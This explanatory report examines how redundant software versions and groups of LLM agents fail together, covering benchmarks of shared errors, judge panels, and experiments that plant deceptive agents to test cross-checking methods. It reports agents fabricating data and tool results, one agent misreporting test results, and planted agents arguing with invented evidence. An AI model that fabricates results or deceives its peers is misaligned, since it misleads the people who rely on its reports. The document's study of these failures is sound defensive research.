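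Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. But in a later analysis of the bugs, Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson also found unrelated mistakes, in different parts of the programs, that caused failures on the same inputs. Certain special cases were difficult in several ways, so one programmer might mishandle them at one step and another at a different step. Comparing the programs' code wouldn't necessarily have revealed that they would fail together.

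Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a mathematical explanation in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average of θ, the failure rate of a typical program. Independence would give just p². The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes separately written programs fail together more often than independent ones would.

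For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a new program has a 10% chance of failing on each of these and never fails on the others. A typical program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. Fortuna and Bertalanič describe the same mechanism for copies of a language model, except that here the randomness comes from who writes the program rather than from how a model samples its answer.

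Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other, and which can be negative. If programs built with one method fail only on a certain 1% of inputs, and programs built with the other fail only on a different 1%, two programs built with different methods never fail together, which is better than independence. Designers therefore have a reason to choose sources with different weaknesses, and not just to keep similar sources from communicating.

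Voting helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment even though the versions were not deliberately made different. The following averages come from their failure counts and assume that a three-version vote fails whenever two of the versions fail.

| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version | 702 |
| Three versions with a vote | 37 |
| Three versions with a vote, if failures were independent | About 1 |

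Voting among three versions cut failures by a factor of about 19 on average, but the factor would have been more than 600 if the versions had failed independently. Both sides of the argument over N-version programming can therefore cite the same data. A buyer would also have to consider whether the money for the two extra versions would have prevented more failures if spent on testing a single version.

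The table counts a vote as failed whenever two versions fail, even if their outputs differ, although the lack of a majority would serve as a warning in that case. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) built a model that separates agreement from correctness for programs with few possible outputs.

### What agent pipelines have recorded

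Most agent pipelines have no vote of this kind. Many have one agent review another's work instead. The best-known study of how such systems fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan, Shuyi Yang and colleagues (2025). Six experts closely read the logs of about 150 runs and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. Annotators then labeled the same logs separately and refined the definitions until their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, reached 0.88 out of a maximum of 1. A language model, checked against the human labels, then applied the list to a larger collection, which grew to more than 1,600 runs of seven agent systems.

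Three of the 14 kinds of failure concern verification: stopping before the work is finished, checking too little or nothing, and checking incorrectly. Together they made up between a fifth and a quarter of the labeled failures. In one example, agents wrote a chess program, and the reviewing agent checked that it compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. The reviewer was nominally a second source, but it never examined the evidence that would have exposed the error.

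A reviewer that checks only whether a file opens and contains the expected variables could easily let a fabrication through. It would have accepted the random numbers labeled as climate data in *From FAIR to AWARE*, and the next agent in the pipeline would have had no reason to treat them differently from real data.

Fabrication has also occurred in commercial use. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had filled a database with invented people and misreported test results. Lemkin kept asking questions, but another agent in his place might have built on the invented records without asking where they came from.

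Logs and case reports like these can show that a failure happens, and often the steps that lead to it, but not how frequently it happens. The percentages from Cemri and colleagues are shares of the failures they labeled, in systems and tasks they chose, with models that are now old. These percentages don't measure the proportion of agent reports that are false, and the categories don't separate invented results from honest mistakes that a reviewer missed.

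The failures that get reported are also unlikely to be typical. Flight 888T flew almost normally for more than half an hour with two frozen sensors, and if the crew had skipped the low-speed check, perhaps nobody would have investigated. A fabricated figure that looks reasonable and does no obvious harm will rarely appear in a case report.

Even aviation, with its flight recorders and official investigators, has trouble estimating such rates. After the A321 incident, the BFU received analyses of airline data on how often individual sensors had stuck at a constant value. The analyses used different algorithms, and the BFU didn't know enough about them to determine how likely another incident was. An operator of AI agents could do better with random checks, which also cover reports nobody has complained about.

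## Measurements of how often AI models make things up and how often they agree when wrong

To choose f for a group of AI agents, a designer needs to know how often a single agent is faulty and how much more often several agents fail together than they would if their failures were independent. Tests of language models have measured both, but mostly with exam questions rather than with agents working in a pipeline.

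### How often one model guesses

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. It originally had 6,000 questions in six fields, which an AI agent generated from academic and industry sources. A model can answer each question or decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 25% (10 of 40), even though it got only 10% of all the questions wrong.

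In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder version from October, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

A low fabrication rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong, so it supplied more true facts but more than four times as many false ones. The cautious model has an advantage in a redundant group, because when an agent declines to answer, the consumer can see that it failed and loses a vote without a false answer gaining one. In He and Yu's terms, that failure counts against the budget u instead of e.

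These figures also go out of date quickly. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, and it tests memory, whereas an agent in a pipeline usually has a document or a tool to consult. A wrong answer from memory may also be a mistake rather than a fabrication, since it comes with no claim that the model looked anything up. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents in a pipeline fabricate reports. Designers need the share of false reports among all the reports in their own pipeline, which they can estimate by checking a random sample against the original sources.

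### How often wrong models choose the same answer

Even accurate fault rates for each agent aren't enough to predict how often a majority will be wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Their largest dataset had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Another had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

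| Leaderboard | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because even unrelated models would favor the more plausible wrong options. But a plausible wrong answer can win a vote whether or not the models are related.

Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy made a bigger difference than company. Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm data gives 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

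Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A consumer that judged independence by the developer's name would have counted them as two separate sources.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond what independent models would show:

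similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they would pick the same wrong option, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

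This matters when a consumer asks one model to check another, because a checker tends to approve mistakes it would have made. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark other models' written answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

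Models can become more similar and still share fewer mistakes if they also become more accurate. Suppose two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They agree on a false answer 12% of the time. If their successors are both wrong on 5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 80% of those, they agree on a false answer 4% of the time. The consumer of their reports is better off overall, but when both models are wrong, it is less likely to notice.

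### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the other kind of dependence: how often models fail on the same questions, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the usual formula the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

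A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges who had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The real judges were all wrong on the same 51 items, whereas the simulation predicted fewer than one such item.

The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and it was right on 90.9% of them. On the other 29, all nine chose the same wrong label. On a further 22 items, all nine were wrong but didn't agree. The odds that a unanimous answer was right were therefore about 10 to 1, compared with about 5,000 to 1 if the judges had been independent. These counts also give an example value for e, which He and Yu didn't measure. All nine judges endorsed the same false answer on 2.9% of all items, so for an accepted risk of 1%, e is nine out of nine and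 no voting threshold is safe.

In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt or sampling answers more randomly changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Keeping only the best judge from each family cut the effective number of votes to 1.93. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Standard ways of weighting the judges by their reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and the independent panel. A method that also accounted for the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another.

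Human disagreement over the right answers can't explain much of the result. The answer key was only a majority opinion, and Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes, and on a separate test with fixed right answers they had 1.99.

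The figure of 94% is less certain. Kohli allowed for difficulty by grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them, but the items that are hard for people may not be the same ones that are hard for models. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in difficulty, the mechanism that Fortuna and Bertalanič described for copies of one model. A consumer faces the same shared failures in either case, but would need to know the cause to choose better sources.

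### Wrong answers that scatter

Panels of models have done much better on mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model, Qwen3-235B, write 12 candidate solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. In the jury method, four models from different developers each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the method chose the candidate that matched the most of their answers. The alternatives included a vote among the 12 candidates and four reward models, networks trained to score solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on three tests: MATH-500, a set of competition problems; AIME 2024, a harder competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

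| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the 12 candidates | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Best of the four reward models | 95.6% | 56.7% | 32.3% |
| Jury of four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

The jury scored slightly higher than the best reward model on MATH-500 and GPQA, but the difference could be due to chance. The jury clearly beat the other three reward models on MATH-500. It needs no training, but it needs four full solutions to every problem, while a reward model only has to read the candidates.

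The jury's errors weren't independent, but its members usually gave different wrong answers, which helped it succeed. The average correlation between models from different developers was 0.47 in Liu's tests, higher than the 0.39 among Kohli's judges. Four models with a correlation of 0.47 count as only 1.7 independent votes.

Liu describes a panel of M models with three quantities: their average accuracy a, the correlation r between their errors, and the chance s that a mistaken model gives the most tempting wrong answer. Each problem has its own probability p that a model will solve it, and, as with Fortuna and Bertalanič's copies, the more p varies around the average a, the higher r is. (Formally, p follows a beta distribution with parameters ak and (1 − a)k, where k = 1/r − 1.) On a given problem the models succeed or fail independently. Those that fail give the tempting answer with probability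 s, and otherwise each makes a mistake of its own. The probability that all M models give the same tempting wrong answer is then

sᴹ × the average of (1 − p)ᴹ over all problems

Liu calls this the shared-error floor, because no consumer that looks only at agreement can detect these errors.

These are the model's probabilities that the right answer gets the most votes among seven agents that are each right 80% of the time. Ties count as failures.

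| Correlation between errors | All wrong answers the same (s = 1) | All wrong answers different (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 94% |

With a correlation of 0.4, the effective number of votes is about 2.1 in both columns, but the vote fails 16% of the time when the wrong answers are all the same and 6% when they are all different. The consumer also gets more warning when the wrong answers differ, because the seven agents never unanimously give a false answer, as they do 2.7% of the time when the wrong answers are the same.

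The number of possible answers explains much of the contrast between Kohli's results and Liu's. Kohli's judges had only two wrong labels to choose from, so mistaken judges often had to agree. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, which have a thousand possible answers, the jury's vote failed on 26 of 60, but its four members never all gave the same wrong answer. Sixty problems are too few to rule out a unanimous error rate of up to about 5%. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the four were unanimously wrong on 14% of questions.

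Models can give the same wrong answer even when many answers are possible. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the jury's vote was wrong on 2.7% of problems, and on about half of those all four models gave the same wrong answer. False agreement was rare there more because the models were accurate than because their mistakes differed.

Liu's equation predicted the vote's accuracy to within 2.8 percentage points on average over seven tests. Measuring its inputs takes a few hundred questions with known answers, so a consumer can't use it to predict how well a panel will do on a new kind of task.

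The science results are somewhat suspect. The jury's vote was right on only 36.9% of the GPQA questions, but one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 63% of a sample of GPQA questions right in a separate experiment by Ding, described below. Grading errors may partly explain the low score. Liu inspected the six GPQA questions on which the four models were counted as unanimously wrong and found that two of the answers were right but in a form the grading program didn't accept.

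The other four were real errors with a recognizable cause. In one, every model gave the energy per mole, as textbooks conventionally do, but the answer key gave it per gram. Seven agents could similarly all report a company's revenue for the calendar year when the consumer meant the financial year.

The method also works for programs, although few voters could compare them by their text. Liu ran the programs on the same inputs and counted them as agreeing if their outputs matched. When all the panel's programs agreed, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel split. A consumer could compare agents' calculations the same way, by running their code on the same data instead of comparing explanations.

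### The best member and the average member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help.

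That conclusion depends on comparing the vote with the best model. Averaging the individual scores from this study and Kohli's gives another comparison:

| Panel | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine judges | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Fifteen models on Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

On Colombian law, the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models. A consumer who knows which model is best should prefer it to the vote, but identifying that model requires questions with known answers, and the best model on one kind of question may not be the best on another. Liu concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member of a very unequal panel, but defends voting for people who don't know which member is strongest.

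These comparisons cover only ordinary mistakes. A consumer that relies on the best agent alone has no protection if that agent fabricates a report, so its fault bound is zero. Giving up 6 percentage points of accuracy on Colombian law, as the vote does, could be reasonable in exchange for withstanding a few bad agents, depending on how common they are.

All 15 models were wrong on only five questions, and at least one model was right on each of the other 98.4%. If the consumer had looked up the law whenever the models disagreed, it could therefore have recovered most of the right answers that the vote missed.

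### When a model agrees with itself

Asking one model the same question several times is cheaper than assembling a panel. Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 students on a graduate course who put each GPQA or AIME question to a model 50 times. In all 12 combinations of test and model set-up, the majority answer was more often correct when agreement was stronger, but the link was weak to moderate (rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59).

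Agreement was least informative for GPT-4.1, the largest model. At least 80% of its answers were the same in 77% of the GPQA trials, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those trials. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent. On the same questions, its majority answer was wrong in 36% of the trials that reached 80% agreement. When a model gives the same answer nearly every time, the consumer has little variation from which to judge its confidence.

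In every set-up, agreement was a better guide to whether an answer was right on AIME than on GPQA, as expected if wrong answers vary more when more are possible. Some of the agreement on GPQA depended on the order of the options rather than on the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of them. A consumer could therefore ask a question in several forms and distrust any answer that changes with the form.

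Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. In each pair, both models missed the same 12 to 15 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of those. The models' preferences for certain answer letters would alone have produced 27% to 38% agreement. The samples are small, and the answer key may be wrong on a few questions, which would make two correct models look as if they shared an error.

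Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalyzed Ding's data to find out why a model's repeated answers to a question agree when they are wrong. They estimated from other trials how often the model gave each possible answer, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and measured how much the draws agreed. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers in GPQA and 59% to 78% in AIME. In a new experiment with five open-weight models and a fixed procedure, it reproduced practically all of it.

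This supports Fortuna and Bertalanič's description of copies as independent draws from the answers the model tends to give. The students had written their own prompts, and Zhang and colleagues could account for the remaining agreement by letting the model's tendencies vary between trials. So a different prompt may sometimes change the model's most likely answer, which adding another copy with the same prompt can't do.

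Errors that a model repeats every time are the hardest to find by checking for consistency. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which detectors that rely on consistency did worse than chance on such errors, presumably because a repeated mistake looks more reliable than a correct answer that varies somewhat.

### Invented citations and tool results

Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and most of the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. Fabricated citations and tool results are free text, for which there is much less data. Some comes from Manrique and colleagues, who also asked their 15 models for written answers about Colombian law, without internet access, and had an AI judge check 5,140 citations of numbered laws and rulings.

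| Citation | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% |
| Real, but doesn't support the claim | 45.2% |
| Doesn't exist | 1.6% |

The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for the worst model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4, which was also the judge. Legal reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The judge marked GPT-5.4's answers more harshly than the reviewers did, so it doesn't seem to have favored its own answers.

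A consumer that checks only whether each cited law exists would catch about 3% of the bad citations here, and would have to read the law to catch the rest. The models were working from memory, so agents that can open the legal texts might do much better.

The written questions that were hardest for the models mostly asked for one exact fact, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a recent law applied, and almost all the models failed on them. A vote could still be useful if each model named a different judge, because the disagreement would show the consumer that the answers were unreliable. If most models named the same well-known judge, the consumer would receive a shared guess as if it were a fact.

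Gurram, and separately Kaynar and colleagues, measured how often single agents invent tool results, but there is little data on how often two agents invent the same result. That probably depends on the cause of the fabrication. If seven agents received the same half of a file, as one agent did in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, they would probably all report the same wrong total, even if they ran on seven unrelated models. If the file didn't open and each agent made up a figure, the seven figures might differ, unless the agents all used a number they remembered, such as the previous year's revenue. An operator could measure how often invented results match by breaking the same tool for several agents at once and comparing what they report.

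## Experiments that plant faulty agents in a group

Planting faulty agents in a group lets researchers measure how well a cross-checking method withstands false reports, because they know how many there are, which nobody knows in a working pipeline. They also choose how the faulty agents behave, which strongly affects the results. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, planted a single deceptive agent among seven. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, planted a bad answer and several evaluators that gave it full marks. Four papers mentioned earlier also report such experiments.

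| Experiment | Faulty agents | What they did | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | One of seven in the main tests | Argued for wrong answers with invented evidence | 805 open questions and 500 reading questions |
| *Can AI Agents Agree?* | One to four, added to eight honest agents | Tried to prevent agreement while seeming cooperative | 25 runs per setting |
| Anand and Pappas | Varying numbers, added to 15 honest agents | Proposed numbers near the ends of the scale | 30 runs per setting, or 10 in follow-up tests |
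| *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* | Six of seven in the main tests | Tried to answer correctly, using a weaker model | 10 questions per task |
| *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* | Usually one of seven, plus two agents with a weaker model | Sent an answer to an unrelated question and claimed full confidence | 30 or 100 questions in the first tests, and full benchmarks in others |
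| Jo and Park | One of 10 answering agents and up to seven of 15 evaluators | Inserted advertisements, altered numbers and gave dishonest marks | One question |

### One deceptive agent and no check

Wolf and colleagues tested a design called Mixture of Agents. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a seventh, the aggregator, reads the improved answers and writes the final one. The design has no rule for rejecting a bad answer, so the final answer depends on how the aggregator treats the answers it reads.

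In one test, a judge model compared answers to open-ended questions with those of an older version of GPT-4. Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of the comparisons on its own and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest group. Wolf and colleagues then told one agent in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion, using false evidence if that helped. The win rate fell to 37.9%, so one deceptive agent canceled the benefit of the other five.

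The other test used multiple-choice questions about passages that the aggregator couldn't see. The honest agents knew the right answer and wrote arguments for it. A deceptive agent, which Wolf and colleagues call an opposer, argued for a wrong option and against the right one, and could invent content that wasn't in the passage. This table shows the percentage of questions the group got right:

| What each agent read | Aggregator | All agents honest | One opposer |
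|---|---|---|---|
| A different part of the passage | Mixtral 8x22B | 92.8% | 44.3% |
| The whole passage | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| The whole passage | Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| The whole passage | Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 91.8% |

In the first row, no other agent had read the opposer's part of the passage, so none could contradict what it said about that part. A pipeline in which every agent does a different job is in the same situation. In the other rows, the honest agents had all read the text that the opposer misrepresented, and the damage was much smaller. The setup in the first row also had a different aggregator and an opposer that ignored the other agents' arguments, but Wolf and colleagues found in a separate comparison that dividing the passage made deception more harmful.

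A false report also lowered accuracy much more than a missing one did. When Wolf and colleagues withheld the opposer's response from the aggregator in the first set-up, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points, even though the group lost one part of the passage.

Agents that were sincerely mistaken did less damage than agents that lied. Some planted agents, called promoters, received a wrong answer as if it were the right one and argued for it in good faith. With the whole passage available and Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator, one promoter lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%, while one opposer lowered it to 87.8%.

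Faulty agents at the start of the chain did more harm than those near the end. With three opposers in the first layer, the group got 23.2% of the questions right, although the three agents in the second layer were honest and knew the right answers. With an honest first layer and three opposers in the second, the group got 64.2% right. Wolf and colleagues explain that the opposers in the second layer read honest arguments first, which made their deception less effective. These opposers did more damage when they ignored those arguments.

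Wolf and colleagues then added a check that converts the three responses from the second layer into lists of numbers representing their meaning, sorts them into two clusters, and discards the smaller cluster before the aggregator reads anything. This raised accuracy on the divided passages from 44% to 82% and restored the full win rate on the open-ended questions. The check works like a vote among three sources, which can withstand one fault. If two of the three responses were deceptive and similar, it would probably discard the honest one.

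In another check, the aggregator answered once for each non-empty subset of the three responses, and the most common answer became the final one. This check was less accurate, at 61%, perhaps because four of the seven subsets include the deceptive response.

### Agreeing on a number

Two experiments gave language models a numerical version of the generals' problem. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, each honest agent starts with a random value between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent announces a value with a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The run ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if all the honest agents finish with the same value and at least one of them started with it.

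Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded when every agent was honest. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning the Qwen3-14B agents that malicious agents might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none. A few lines of ordinary code would have succeeded every time by having each agent announce its starting value and then adopt the lowest value announced.

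The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one malicious agent made success much rarer. Most failed runs reached the time limit without agreement, and the honest agents seldom stopped on an invalid result. *Can AI Agents Agree?* concludes that malicious agents mainly prevent agreement rather than corrupt its outcome.

That conclusion depends heavily on the malicious agents' instructions. They won if time ran out, they had no particular value to promote, and the researchers advised them that voting to continue was usually best. With four malicious agents in a group of 12, the game could end early only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. An agent that fabricates a revenue figure has the opposite aim of getting the others to accept it quickly.

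Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using the small model Llama 3.2 3B. The honest agents had to hold the same value, whatever it was, after a fixed number of rounds. They often failed, even when the group satisfied n ≥ 3f + 1. Anand and Pappas then had software remove the f highest and f lowest values from the list before each honest agent read it, with f set to the true number of faulty agents. Agreement rose to nearly 100%.

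An operator wouldn't normally know the number of faulty agents, so Anand and Pappas also fixed the filter at f = 6 and varied the true number:

| Faulty agents present | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but in the first row, discarding 12 values helped even though all the agents were honest. Some of the filter's benefit probably comes from giving a small model a shorter, more uniform list rather than from removing malicious values.

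The filter also kept working when there were too many faulty agents for the 3f + 1 rule, which means eight or more with 15 honest agents. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding this limit only means that some adversary could defeat the group, and that theirs was weak. The faulty agents didn't know about the filter, and some aimed near 0 and the others near 50, which are the values that trimming removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated adversary could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range.

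The filter added little in a second network, where not every agent could receive messages from all the others. Even without it, the honest agents agreed in most runs with up to four faulty agents, the largest number for which the network met the theoretical condition.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports success with six of seven agents faulty, although the 3f + 1 rule allows only two. Its method attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every answer. Each agent first adopts any answer it receives that has a higher confidence than its own. The answer with the highest average confidence then wins, and the number of agents that gave it matters only in a tie. If six agents report revenue of $53.0 million with a confidence of 0.6 and one reports $48.2 million with a confidence of 0.9, the method selects $48.2 million.

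The agents state their own confidence in one version of the method, and a probe supplies it in the other. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it writes. The researchers trained the probe on answers they had labeled right or wrong.

With the probe, the final answer was right on all ten questions in every task and every network. But the six "Byzantine" agents followed the procedure and tried to answer correctly. They ran on Llama 3, while the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1, and they couldn't tamper with the probe's reading of their activations. In He and Yu's terms, their mistakes count toward e, the budget for honest errors, and f was zero.

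The researchers also chose questions that the stronger model would get right and the weaker one would get wrong. In the probe tests, exactly one-seventh of the agents' first answers were right, as they would be if the honest agent was always right and the other six were always wrong. The method then had to pick out the one right answer, the task the researchers had trained the probe to do.

The probe is therefore more like an outside check than a vote, and the 3f + 1 rule doesn't apply to a receiver that can recognize right answers without counting votes. The probe judged about 85% of new mathematics answers correctly, so the perfect score probably wouldn't hold on a larger, less selective set of questions. Even if the questions had been a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

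The results with stated confidence have a different weakness. Here the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the six others on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When every agent could communicate with every other, the final answer was right on nine of ten mathematics questions. But 70% of the agents' first answers were already right, so the "faulty" agents' first answers were right at least 65% of the time on average.

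On safety questions where the right response is to help, such as how to kill someone in a video game, only 26% of the first responses were right, and the final answer was right on three questions out of ten.

The same paper provides a fairer comparison with the classical theory by using scripted agents that gave fixed answers. A group of seven withstood two or three faulty agents before collapsing, about as many as an honest majority allows.

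*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested the version with stated confidence, which reportedly withstood six faulty agents, against one agent that always claims a confidence of 1.0. The group had four agents using GPT-5, two using the weaker GPT-4o, and the adversary. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent able to communicate with every other, the average accuracy of the seven fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. The GPT-5 agents fell from 85% to 17%, because the method made them replace correct answers with one that had a higher claimed confidence.

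### Letting the receiver judge

The alternative in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, called Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what the agents claim about themselves. It has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question, scores its own answer from 0 to 1, and sends the answer to the others.
2. Each receiver works through the problem again and scores every answer it has received.
3. The receiver drops up to f of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that scored below its own.
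4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer. The researchers tell it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that answer is right.

The agents repeat the last three steps for six rounds. With seven agents this takes 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven for a simple vote. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after the exchange, in a setup where every agent could receive messages from every other. The last three rows are mathematics tests.

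| Test | Vote by claimed confidence | Scoring by the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH, 100 questions | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT 2025, with three adversaries | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

In the last row, four honest agents using GPT-5.6 Sol began with every answer right, so the 57.1% is four agents out of seven. After six rounds, they were still right 93% of the time under receiver scoring, compared with 10% under the confidence vote.

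Receiver scoring prevented most of the damage but seldom made the group more accurate than the strong agents alone. On the MATH questions, the GPT-4o-mini agents were right 81% of the time before the exchange and 78% after it. The method's measured accuracy also depends on the number of rounds. On the commonsense questions, the GPT-5 agents were right 70% of the time after five rounds and about 83% after six. The paper compares its method only with the confidence vote. A plain vote on the first answers would have been another useful comparison, because one irrelevant answer could hardly have changed the result.

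The method's guarantee comes from the theory of trimming. If each agent has at most f faulty neighbors and the network is (f + 1)-robust, every answer that survives the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Trimming revenue figures limits how far the result can be from the honest reports, but this guarantee limits only the scores, which are the receiver's opinion of each answer.

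Suppose a receiver with f = 1 scores its own answer 0.8, three honest answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a persuasive fabrication 0.95. It drops the honest answer that scored 0.5 and keeps the fabrication. The guarantee holds because 0.95 is higher than 0.5, but the fabrication has the highest score, and the receiver has instructions to prefer high scores.

A blind spot shared by the receiver and the sender has the same effect. If both would read the wrong row of the accounts, the receiver scores the wrong figure high and the right one low. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* acknowledges a related problem, in which an overconfident agent rejects its neighbors' correct answers and stays wrong. Goel and colleagues found that models tend to approve mistakes they would have made themselves.

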